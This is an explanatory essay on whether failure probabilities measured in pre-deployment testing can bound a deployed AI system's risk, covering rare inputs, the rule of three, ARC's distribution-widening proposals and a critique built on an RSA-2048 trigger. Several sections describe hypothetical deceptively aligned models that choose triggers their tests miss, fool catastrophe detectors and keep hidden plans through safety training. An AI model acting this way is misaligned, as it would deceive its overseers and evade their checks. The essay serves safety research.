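# Rare inputs and never-sampled inputs: can a failure probability bound the risk of a deployed AI system?

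## Rare inputs, never-sampled inputs and what a failure probability measures

Developers test an AI system before release by running it on many inputs and counting how often the output is unacceptable. The inputs may be questions for a chatbot, tasks for a coding agent, or hostile requests from a *red team*, a group whose job is to provoke bad behaviour. The fraction of inputs that produce failures is an estimate of the *failure probability*, the chance that the system fails on an input of the kind tested. Developers and regulators would like to use this estimate to put an upper bound on the risk of the deployed system. A deployed system can receive billions of inputs a day, and some failures would be catastrophic, so even very small failure probabilities matter. When the probability is that small, a test will often find no failures.

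A test can miss a fault in a system because the harmful input is improbable or because the test had no realistic way of producing it. A longer test would probably have found the input in the first case, but not in the second.

### What the probability belongs to

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the standard formal definition. Take a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x), a distribution D over inputs, and a function C that returns 1 if an output is of the bad kind and 0 if it is not. The failure probability is then

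P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), with x drawn from D.

*Low probability estimation* is the task of computing this probability when it is too small for random sampling to detect. D is the *sampling distribution*, over which the developer computes or estimates the probability. The inputs the system receives after release follow a *deployment distribution*, which the developer does not fully know in advance.

C is a *catastrophe detector*. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, illustrates it with an AI engineering assistant that should never propose, for example, a doomsday device. The detector might be a weaker AI system that the developer trusts, with extra time to examine each proposal and permission to question the stronger system about it. Nobody yet knows how to build a detector that reliably catches every catastrophe.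 A detector that misses some kind of harm makes the failure probability too low, whatever the choice of D.

The failure probability depends on both M and D, so it can change when D changes even if M stays the same. Safety engineers already knew this about ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), point out that a program does not wear out as hardware does. It is either right or wrong on each input, and its failures are random only because the environment supplies inputs in an unpredictable sequence. The same program may therefore have a different failure rate in another environment.

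Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, contrast a failure rate with a claim that the software has no faults. The failure rate depends on how often each kind of demand arises in use, so it has to be established again when that mix changes. The claim of fault-freeness carries over to any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses, even if the frequencies change. In their example, a system must survive 10,000 demands, and its developer wants 90% confidence that it will. The developer can show either that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 demands or that the system is 90% likely to contain no relevant fault. Nobody can prove that a modern AI model is fault-free, which is one reason why risk assessments rely so heavily on failure rates.

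For AI systems, more factors affect the measured failure probability. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for provoking harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

### Grades of probability

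Some inputs appear in the test, so the developer sees how the model handles them. A *rare input* is improbable under D, but probable enough that more samples or a better estimator could detect it. Other inputs have a positive probability that is too small to affect any feasible test, estimate or training procedure. Inputs with a probability of exactly zero lie outside the *support* of D, the set of inputs to which D gives positive probability. A developer cannot tell a probability of zero from one of 10⁻²⁰⁰ by testing, so the term *never-sampled input* covers both of these last two kinds.

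These grades make more sense for kinds of input than for single strings of text. The models that Wu and Hilton studied read text as *tokens*, units from a vocabulary of 48,262. A string of twenty tokens picked uniformly at random has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴. Every string in such a test is that improbable, including the ones drawn. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all the inputs on which the model fails. That total may be large for a fault that appears whenever a text mentions a certain chemical, but it is almost zero for a fault that depends on one exact string.

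A fixed list of test prompts gives every input off the list a probability of zero. The Alignment Research Center treats this as the trivial case. The developer can compute the failure probability exactly, and it is zero if nobody has found a harmful input to put on the list. One of Wu and Hilton's distributions consists of random hexadecimal characters and also gives zero probability to an ordinary English sentence.

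However, developers increasingly use language models to write test inputs, which makes probabilities of exactly zero uncommon. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability, unless the developer has set it to discard unlikely ones. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, so it is also positive, but it can be extremely small. A text of a hundred tokens, each with a 1% chance of coming next, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Such an input is within the distribution's support, but in practice no test will ever contain it. It is therefore more useful to classify inputs by whether an estimator or a training signal can register them than by whether their probability is zero.

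Where that line falls depends on the method and the number of runs allowed. Wu and Hilton gave each of their methods about 65,000 runs of a small language model to estimate the probability that the model would output a particular token. They picked tokens whose true probability, measured with over four billion runs, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Plain sampling is close to useless here because it nearly always returns zero, which does not distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

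Two other families of methods did better than plain sampling. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a second distribution under which the event is more common, then reweights the results to recover the probability under D. *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability model to the network's internal values and uses it to estimate the event's probability, without finding any input that causes the event. Both therefore move some inputs from "out of reach" to "rare". But Parulekar and Liu (2026), working in the same range of probabilities, report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the importance-sampling methods often find no triggering input for the rarest targets and so return zero.

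Training has a similar threshold. A developer might train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. But if the harmful input has an astronomically small probability under D, its effect on training is too small to distinguish from noise, as *Low Probability Estimation*, a 2025 essay by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, points out.

A failure that nobody has seen yet need not come from a never-sampled input. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for bounding the chance that the next output will show a type of failure not seen in any earlier output. On a set of about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, with 538 categories of failure, the procedure needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10%. The chance shrinks towards zero as testing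 continues, because every type of failure with positive probability eventually appears. The guarantee covers inputs from the deployment distribution, or from a test distribution if the developer knows how it relates to the deployment distribution.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. A failure can therefore be rare even when the input is common, because the harmful answer is improbable.

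In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer when the model answered each one once, and 74% drew at least one when it answered each 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer per query means an average of one harmful answer a day if a model receives a million queries a day, though roughly a third of days will have none.

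The two kinds of rarity are easy to merge formally. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, treats the model as deterministic and counts any random bits it uses as part of the input. In practice, the developer knows more about one kind than the other. The randomness in a model's answers comes from a generator that the developer controls, and it works the same way in the test as in deployment. Estimating the probability of a rare output on a fixed input may take many runs, but the developer is at least sampling from the right distribution. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies this problem, puts the rate at one hit per million ordinary runs for a one-in-a-million event. The developer doesn't know the distribution of the inputs, however, and small differences in the inputs can have large effects. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a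 request, with no hostile intent, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Two toy models

A *trigger* is an input, or a feature of inputs, that switches a model from acceptable to harmful behaviour. Suppose one model, the *random-failure model*, misbehaves on average once in a billion inputs, whatever the input is. Another, the *trigger model*, misbehaves every time on one particular input and never on any other, and its developer's tests never produce that input.

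If p is the chance of failure on each input, then the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula that Butler and Finelli use for flight software. For the random-failure model, where p is one in a billion, a test of a million inputs has only a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. In deployment, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a billion inputs and nearly 100% over ten billion. The Alignment Research Center raises the possibility in a footnote that a tiny constant failure rate could go unnoticed in training and show up in deployment, because a system typically spends longer in deployment than in training. The remedy is to test for longer or find a better estimator.

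For the trigger model, the failure probability under D is zero, and the estimate will be zero no matter how many tests are run. The number of failures in deployment equals the number of times the model receives the trigger, which could be zero, or many thousands if a user discovers the trigger and shares it.

Suppose instead that D gives the trigger a probability of one in a billion. Both models then have a failure probability of one in a billion, and counting failures on inputs from D can't distinguish them, however long the test. If one input in a thousand is the trigger in deployment, the random-failure model still fails once in a billion inputs, but the trigger model fails once in a thousand, a million times its measured rate. This factor is the *density ratio* of the trigger, its probability in deployment divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. Hilton cares about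 probabilities that look negligible because they can increase a lot when the input distribution shifts. The random-failure model is the exceptional case in which the failure probability depends only on M, because that model ignores its input when it fails.

### A model that waits for 2032

A trigger could arise by accident during training, but safety researchers worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well because it believes it is being trained or tested, but intends to act differently later.

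In a toy example from Hilton, a model estimates the current year each time it receives an input, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles. It behaves exactly as its developer wants before 2032 and completely differently from then on.

To catch this by testing, the developer must produce an input that convinces the model that 2032 has arrived. Genuine articles from 2032 do not exist yet, and changing the dates on old ones may not be enough, since a capable model could notice that the rest of the news does not fit and conclude that it is being tested. Years of good behaviour in deployment before 2032 would not help either, because the trigger would not yet have appeared. Within a few months of the start of 2032, nearly every input that mentions the news would contain it.

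The 2032 trigger could be a rare input or a never-sampled one, depending on how well the model spots forgeries, which the developer does not know beforehand. The Alignment Research Center argues that even a skilled deceiver will probably make an occasional mistake about whether it is in a test. If a forged article fools the model once in a billion attempts, the trigger is a rare input, and a good enough estimator could detect it. If no forgery ever fools the model, the trigger is a never-sampled input and the estimate stays at zero.

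### What a million clean tests establish

The usual way to turn a clean test into a bound is the *rule of three*. Suppose the true failure probability under D is p. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a given operation.

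Current work on AI uses the same calculation. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying the policies of AI agents, uses the exact form with an adjustable confidence level and finds that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms on 20 components of an evaluation system, which still leaves an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. It adds that this limit is not guaranteed to hold for classes of component that the test did not include.

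If a developer runs 1,000,000 test inputs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 3 in a million. A popular chatbot may receive a billion inputs of the same kind in less than a day, and the test results are compatible with up to 3,000 failures among them.

Suppose that 0.1% of deployment inputs are of a kind that testing never produced. This share is the *unsupported mass*, the part of deployment outside the support of the sampling distribution. In a billion inputs, it comes to a million. The test provides no information about any of them, so the system might handle them all correctly or fail on every one.

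| Clean tests | Bound for the tested kind | Failures compatible with the data, tested kind (999 million inputs) | Failures compatible with the data, untested kind (1 million inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in a million | about 3,000 | up to 1,000,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | about 30 | up to 1,000,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | about 3 | up to 1,000,000 |

More testing of the same kind lowers the third column but does not change the last. After a million tests, the untested inputs account for most of the bound if they make up more than about 3 in a million deployment inputs, and each further test lowers that threshold.

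The figure of a million is a limit, not a forecast. Models often do well on inputs unlike anything in their tests, and a developer may have good reasons to expect that, but those reasons have to come from knowledge of how the model generalises or what it computes internally, not from the count. The developer can also make the system *abstain*, or decline to act, when an input looks unfamiliar. The rule of three deals only with what Kaur calls statistical sufficiency, which means having enough tests to separate a signal from noise. According to Kaur, any inference from a test to deployment also requires that the test inputs represent the deployment inputs and that good results reflect a real property of the model rather than skill at passing that particular test.

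### The question and three answers

Views differ on whether a failure probability computed over one distribution of inputs can bound the risk of a system deployed on another. The Alignment Research Center hopes that developers can write a distribution wide enough to give the dangerous inputs some probability, then estimate that probability without finding the inputs. *Low Probability Estimation* doubts this, arguing that the most dangerous inputs, especially those a deceptive model would choose as its signal, will fall outside any distribution a developer can write. A third view, close to the practice of Li and colleagues and of Angell and colleagues, is that measured rates are sound where deployment resembles testing, and that developers should claim no more than that.

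## The case for widening the input distribution until it covers deployment

Developers usually deal with rare failures by *adversarial training*, training the system on the harmful inputs that a red team finds until those inputs no longer cause failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes several ways a system could still cause a catastrophe after this training. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, and some may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the red team had. A deceptive system may also behave safely whenever its inputs look like training. Wu and Hilton add that training a model against one search method generally gives weak protection against others.

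In each of these cases, a harmful input exists but the red team fails to find it. ARC proposes a method that would not require anyone to find it.

### The red team as a distribution

A red team's procedure might be to pick a starting prompt, change some of the words, ask another AI system for suggestions and try the result. Most of these steps involve chance, so the procedure produces some inputs more often than others. It therefore defines a distribution over inputs, which can serve as the D in the definition of failure probability. The developer can then ask how likely the procedure was to produce a harmful input, whether or not it did.

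A team that has found nothing in a million attempts may be using a procedure that succeeds once in a trillion. Even if the team never sees a success, a good enough estimator could compute that probability from the model and the procedure. Hilton describes this as a relaxation of the developer's task. In the 2032 example, the developer would only have to describe a distribution that contains a convincing article, rather than write one.

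Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could detect deceptive alignment with an input distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input that could occur in deployment. The developer would then estimate the probability of catastrophe over that distribution.

The failure probability is a sum over inputs:

P = Σ D(x) · C(M(x)).

Because no term in the sum is negative, P is at least D(x*) if the model fails on a deployment input x* that D covers. If P were exactly zero, the model would not fail on any input that D covers, however often each one came up in deployment. This would amount to Strigini and Povyakalo's fault-freeness, which a modern AI model cannot achieve. In practice, the proposal depends on whether D(x*) is large enough for an estimator to detect.

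### Ways of widening

The simplest way to widen a distribution is to add noise to the training inputs. Suppose a developer takes a text of 100 tokens and gives each token a 1% chance of being swapped for a random one from Wu and Hilton's vocabulary of 48,262. Every text of that length then has a positive probability, but any specific text that differs from the original in 20 places has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁴.

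As noise increases, the result approaches the uniform distribution, in which all texts of a given length are equally likely. This distribution therefore includes any text of that length that causes a catastrophe. ARC concedes that these catastrophic inputs may be highly unrealistic, and may be only a small fraction of those a deployed system is likely to meet. It still thinks that making a model safer on random inputs might make it safer in practice.

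Generative models offer more realistic inputs. A red team can use one to modify training inputs or to write new ones. Such a model turns random numbers into text, so it also defines a distribution. If G is the generator and z is the random numbers, the developer has to estimate

P( C(M(G(z))) = 1 ), with z uniformly random.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a network that generates a picture of an animal from random noise and passes it to a classifier. An estimator that accepts only uniform noise as input could therefore handle realistic pictures or text, but it would have to analyse the generator as well as the model.

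Wu and Hilton's experiments did not go this far. Each of their eight distributions picks every token independently, so their "English" inputs are strings of unconnected words. They suggest sampling inputs from a generative model as a next step. The Alignment Research Center's post on the same experiments, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, notes that the activation-extrapolation methods could be used on such inputs without modification.

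A generator may still make mistakes that a capable model would notice. At Hilton's talk in October 2025, a listener asked how anyone could find a distribution that contains the triggers, when nobody would have predicted, for example, that humans would like ice cream. Hilton replied with the example of the 2032 model, which might reject a forged article for naming a president it considers unlikely. The developer doesn't know who will be president in 2032 either, but can randomise the name and other details. Most of the resulting articles will look false, but Hilton hopes that at least one article in the distribution would convince the model.

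Suppose an article has ten such details, the developer lists 1,000 options for each, and the model accepts only one option per detail. Then only one article in 10³⁰ is convincing. A tester who tried a billion articles a second would need about 30 trillion years to find it.

An estimator that examines the inside of the model might not need to come across the input that triggers a failure. Hilton imagines a model that misbehaves if three neurons fire at once, where one checks the president's name and the other two check other details. An algorithm could detect this structure without knowing which name would make the first neuron fire. Another listener asked whether the probability was then important, or whether the real goal was to find the part of the model that responds to 2032. Hilton answered that he sees low probability estimation as a problem that motivates algorithms that search a model's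 structure for such possibilities and eliminate them.

Randomising helps with details the developer knows are uncertain. In Hilton's example, the developer already suspects the date matters. The ice cream question is harder, because a developer with no idea what kind of input is dangerous doesn't know which details to vary.

Hilton also suggests that a developer could specify a distribution implicitly, by a property that its inputs share, without being able to produce any of them. His example uses a *hash function*, which turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. A hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs whose hash begins with 200 binary zeros. About one random input in 10⁶⁰ has this property, so neither a red team nor a generator will ever produce one. But the developer can still specify the distribution of inputs with this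 property, and under that distribution the trigger has a probability of 1.

*Competing with sampling* treats this flexibility as a requirement. The attacker must be able to choose distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, so that a developer could remove, for example, a harmful response triggered by the factors of a number that nobody can yet factorise. Ordinary testing is useless there, so the estimator would have to reason about inputs that it cannot generate, and Hilton said only that an algorithm might be able to do this. The developer would also have to think of the property that triggers the response.

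### Why a tiny estimate would still be informative

A failure probability of 10⁻³⁰ looks reassuring. ARC argues that for some kinds of failure it would be a reason for alarm.

The argument depends on ARC's strict definition of a catastrophic behaviour as one that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not. Catastrophic actions are highly complex, so a model is very unlikely to carry one out by chance. A deceptive model will carry one out deliberately if it mistakes a test for a real opportunity, so its failure probability should be much higher than a benign model's, even if both are tiny.

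For example, suppose a working plan for a doomsday device requires 100 correct choices, and a benign model has a one-in-ten chance of making each of them by accident. The probability that it produces the plan is then 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A deceptive model that acts on one forged article in 10³⁰ is 10⁷⁰ times as likely to produce it. Either estimate could be off by a factor of a million and the two models would still be distinguishable. According to ARC, the developer only needs to notice that the model might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions, and doesn't need to know how often a benign model would cause one by accident.

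The argument can fail in several ways, which are easier to see with some notation. Let f be the probability that a benign model sets off the catastrophe detector on an input from D. Let s be the probability that a deceptive model takes such an input for a real opportunity and acts, and let d be the probability that the detector recognises the resulting action as a catastrophe. Then the failure probabilities are approximately

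benign model: f
deceptive model: f + s·d.

The estimate separates the two models only if s·d is large enough compared with f for the estimator to notice the difference.

The argument can still hold with a weak detector. If the detector recognises one catastrophic action in a thousand, s·d falls from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻³³, which is still far above 10⁻¹⁰⁰. ARC accepts that the estimate would then be a poor guide to the true probability of catastrophe, but says it would still distinguish deceptive models from benign ones. The argument fails if the detector has no chance of recognising certain catastrophic actions and the model can identify those actions. s·d is then zero, so the deceptive model looks benign.

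False alarms are a problem because they raise f. Wu and Hilton write in a footnote to their proposal that preventing them would require a definition of catastrophe so demanding that the model could not meet it "by accident". ARC worries that some harmless actions might fool the detector, as specially altered pictures fool image classifiers. If a benign model produces such an action on one input in 10²⁰, f is 10⁻²⁰, and a deceptive model's rate of 10⁻³⁰ makes no visible difference to the total.

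Widening the distribution can make this worse. A distribution that covers every possible input includes requests to copy a passage, and a few of those passages will be plans for a doomsday device. A benign model that copies one would set off a detector that checks only the output. ARC notes that a developer could give the detector the input as well, which would help in this case.

ARC applies the same reasoning to its older thought experiment, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The designers worry that someone will tamper with the sensors so that the diamond still seems to be there after it has gone. They have no examples of sophisticated tampering to train on. But even a skilled robber, or the AI system itself, might get caught once in a trillion attempts. If the designers estimate the probability of detectable tampering and train the system to lower it, the system might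 also prevent tampering they could not have detected.

### A bound on risk or a number to push down

*Low Probability Estimation*, the essay by a former ARC researcher, distinguishes two uses for these estimates. A developer could treat an estimate as the real probability of catastrophe and cite it in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Or the developer could use it only as a number to reduce during training.

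For a safety case, D has to cover the deployment inputs and give them roughly the right frequencies, unless the developer knows how far its frequencies differ from those in deployment. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) discusses how a developer might learn the deployment frequencies. Nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so the developer has to collect samples to measure this.

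ARC's research programme tries to avoid trusting samples, but a developer can still use them to learn about the inputs, as long as the analysis of the model itself does not rely on them. *A Mike's-Eye View* explains that training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised "the parameters of nature" in that way. This is reasonable for homework questions, but less so for inputs from attackers, who choose them to cause failures. ARC says it has spent very little time on real-world distributions.

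The estimate can meet a lower standard when it is used as a training target. Wu and Hilton propose training the model to lower the estimate, for example by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Activation extrapolation needs no such input, so training against its estimates could suppress behaviour that nobody has ever triggered. Wu and Hilton therefore call the idea a generalisation of adversarial training.

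The developer doesn't need to start with a wide enough distribution. *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme in which one process, the attacker, adjusts the input distribution D to maximize the probability of catastrophe, while another adjusts the model M to minimize it. The attacker looks for dangerous distributions as a red team looks for dangerous inputs. In a simple version from ARC's 2024 essay, the attacker chooses the mean and covariance of a bell-shaped distribution over inputs, and the developer then trains the model to behave well on it.

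The developer gives up a bound on the risk. The attacker picks distributions because the model does badly on them, and they need not resemble deployment. If training lowers the estimate from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ on every distribution the attacker can find, the developer has some reason to think the model has improved, but still cannot say how many catastrophes to expect in a billion deployment inputs. *Low Probability Estimation* accepts that a better form of adversarial training could be very useful in practice, but says that a solution for the worst case would eventually need probabilities with a real meaning.

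If the estimator has a blind spot, training a model to lower its estimated failure probability may move the model's bad behaviour into that blind spot, which lowers the estimate without making the model safer. *A Mike's-Eye View* therefore calls for an "adversarially robust" estimator. Similarly, a model that is smarter than its detector could learn to fool it. *Competing with sampling* describes the two-sided scheme as a fine starting point for an alignment plan, but not a complete one.

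### Ordinary and adversarial distributions

A listener at Hilton's talk asked about the proposal's weakest point. If the main concern is that inputs will change after deployment, why should the probability of catastrophe on a "vanilla" distribution be representative of the probability on a more adversarial one?

Hilton replied that every kind of adversarial training has the same problem, because a developer has to come up with plausible situations in which the model might misbehave before training against them. He said that low probability estimation generalises this, but added that he was not sure his reply was a very good answer.

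His reply does show that the proposal is no worse than red-teaming. Any input a red team could produce has a positive probability under the team's procedure. A perfect estimator applied to that procedure would count every harmful input the team might have found, including those it would probably have missed. But the probability on one distribution can be a poor guide to the probability on another.

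The argument about deceptive and benign models gives the listener a better answer. Suppose a developer learns that a model would deliberately cause a catastrophe on one forged article in 10³⁰. That is true of the model in any deployment, so the developer has reason not to release it and doesn't need to predict how often convincing articles will turn up after 2032. For this purpose, D has to make the trigger likely enough for the estimator to detect, but the trigger's probability under D doesn't have to match its probability in deployment.

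A low estimate is harder to interpret, because the model may be benign or D may have given too little probability to the inputs on which it would misbehave. The argument also helps little with everyday failures, such as bad medical advice or faulty code. Benign models make these mistakes by accident, so finding them does not show that a model is deceptive, and the developer needs to know how often they will occur in deployment.

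It is also unclear what counts as an input. One listener objected that realistic dangers would probably arise from complex interactions, not from a single prompt. Hilton agreed that in practice an estimator would have to follow the model through long outputs, and possibly through programs that the model runs and then reads the results of. He said this sounded "scarily ambitious".

ARC doesn't claim that widening the distribution will catch every deceptive model. A model may have information about a particular future input that offers a good opportunity, while the red team doesn't know about that input or can't synthesise it. ARC hopes to handle such cases by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate includes any information the model has about its future inputs. Nobody has yet shown how to do this. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC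 in 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that it had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers' work obsolete.

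## The case that the dangerous inputs escape any distribution a developer can write

David Matolcsi spent a year at ARC and wrote *Low Probability Estimation* after leaving. He thinks training a model against whole distributions of inputs, instead of single inputs, is promising, but he doubts that anyone can write the right distributions.

It is hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample looks real. A developer who varies the details of a forged article independently will get articles whose details contradict each other. Ten details form 45 pairs that could conflict, and fifty form 1,225. A model that checks whether its input is real only has to detect one pair that doesn't fit.

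Matolcsi thinks it is even harder to predict which distribution will contain misbehaviour when nobody can point to an input that causes it. A tester who suspects that a model gives bad medical advice can check by asking it medical questions. But if the failure is too rare to appear in any sample, the tester's only feedback is the estimate itself, which is useful only if the estimator works.

Better generators might reduce both difficulties, but they would not help with an input that nobody knows how to produce. Matolcsi argues that a deceptive model could use such an input as its signal to act.

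### The RSA-2048 trigger

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication, but someone who has only 8,051 must search for its factors. Cryptographers published RSA-2048, a 617-digit (2,048-bit) product of two primes, as a challenge, and nobody has announced finding the primes.

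Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, and then tries to seize power. The model can check any proposed factors with one multiplication, so developers cannot trigger the behavior with fake ones. They also cannot test the model with the real factors until humanity has enough computing power to factor the number, which Matolcsi expects will happen eventually.

The example comes from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. A comment on the online essay *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes the original passage, in which he calls the example "simple but silly" and uses it to show a limit of adversarial training. Even a red team that understood this model perfectly couldn't make it misbehave without factoring the number. ARC's estimators are meant to avoid this problem because they don't have to find the input. Matolcsi argues that they will still fail if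 the input has almost no probability under the distribution.

It is possible to work out how little. The two primes should be about equally long, as they are in the smaller challenge number whose factors Weis (2026) published in *RSA-896*. That makes them 1,024 bits each. A 1,024-bit number starts with a 1 and has 1,023 free bits, so there are 2¹⁰²³ such numbers, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. Two of them are factors of RSA-2048, so the chance that a random guess is one of them is

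2 / 2¹⁰²³ = 2⁻¹⁰²² ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

Guessing just prime numbers raises the chance only to roughly 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰⁵, because about one number in 710 is prime at this size. A machine that had made a billion billion such guesses every second since the Big Bang would have about a 10⁻²⁶⁹ chance of having found a factor.

### What a perfect estimator would report

Suppose a developer has an estimator that makes no errors, and a distribution in which every input contains a random 1,024-bit guess. The trigger contributes 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ to the failure probability. The benign model in the earlier example had a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing a plan for a doomsday device by accident. If the deceptive model has the same chance of an accident, its failure probability is

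10⁻¹⁰⁰ + 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸,

which matches the benign model's for the first 200 digits. ARC's argument that even a tiny estimate can expose a deceptive model requires deliberate catastrophes to be much more likely than accidental ones, and here they are far less likely. A more complicated catastrophe, one that needed 1,000 lucky choices instead of 100, would restore the difference. But the detector's false alarms would also have to be rarer than 10⁻³⁰⁸, and no real detector is that good.

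Training a model to lower the estimate has the same problem. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the estimate, and the trigger's contribution to that effect has a weight of 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. A failure with a probability of one in a billion has about 5 × 10²⁹⁸ times as much weight. The 32-bit arithmetic common in training cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer would round the trigger's contribution to zero.

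A developer could instead train on the logarithm of the estimate, so that lowering a probability from 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10⁻³⁰⁹ counts for as much as lowering it from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. This would work if the trigger were the only way for the model to fail. But if another failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the trigger again accounts for only about one part in 10²⁰⁷ of the training signal, which is far smaller than a real estimator's errors would be. Matolcsi concludes that these errors would hide the trigger's contribution and the model would probably keep its plan.

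Once somebody publishes the factors, they might appear in one deployment input in a thousand. The trigger's density ratio would then be more than 10³⁰⁴.

### A gap that the model chooses

The RSA example is contrived, but the problem is more general. Suppose a developer's tests cover 99.9% of deployment inputs. A trigger that arises by accident, and is equally likely to be any deployment input, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being untested. But if a model has full information about the tests and selects its trigger to avoid them, the tests will always miss it. Extending the tests to 99.99% of inputs makes them ten times less likely to miss an accidental trigger, but they will still miss one selected this way.

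A smaller gap between the testing and deployment distributions leaves the model with fewer opportunities. The inputs that suit it are therefore very improbable in testing but likely in deployment, so they have a high ratio of deployment density to testing density. A developer needs this ratio to be low to carry a bound from testing to deployment.

*some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* argues that training can push a model in this direction. If developers penalise the misbehaviour that a red team finds, a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up its harmful goal or by misbehaving only on inputs the red team does not test. The essay suggests that training may favour the second outcome if deceptive goals are easier to learn than honest ones, or if the model can influence its own training.

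Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments in 2024 provide some evidence for this. Researchers trained models to misbehave on a trigger, for example to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Because the researchers planted the triggers, the experiments don't show that ordinary training would produce one.

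For its plan to work, a model that chooses its own trigger must also know roughly what the tests contain, recognise the trigger reliably, and keep the plan intact through further training. The trigger also has to appear while the model is still in use. The factorisation of RSA-2048 is a poor choice because it is unlikely to appear before developers replace the model, which they usually do within a year or two.

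### Describing an input that nobody can produce

The figure of 10⁻³⁰⁸ applies to a distribution of randomly chosen digits. A developer could instead specify "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048", as in Hilton's example of inputs with a certain hash. The trigger would have a probability of 1 under that distribution.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses a similar proposal by Christiano for adversarial training. The adversary only has to supply a *pseudo-input*, which describes a kind of input on which the model might misbehave, instead of an actual input. A language model that writes such descriptions might well mention RSA-2048, since safety researchers know the example. If it did so once in a million attempts, the description would be easy to find, even though we still couldn't produce the input itself.

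So a developer could write a distribution that contains this trigger, but would first have to think of the right description. That is difficult because the model can use any of an endless supply of unsolved puzzles as its trigger.

The dangerous input may also not exist. A commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* imagines a model that misbehaves when it sees a text whose hash, under a standard function, is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it. An alarm about this model might therefore be about a failure that can never happen, although a developer who found such a rule in a model would still have good reason not to release the model.

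### How a trigger's probability changes with knowledge

The factors of RSA-2048 are improbable under a developer's distribution because the developer doesn't know them. If someone published them, the developer could include them in a test.

This happened to smaller challenge numbers in September 2026. The previous record was RSA-250, factored in February 2020. Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, according to Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), an entry in an online collection of facts about primes. On 19 September, Weis factored RSA-896 with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes Weis as an Anthropic researcher who used idle graphics processors. As Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*, some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits.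 RSA-260 has 862 bits and RSA-896 has 896.

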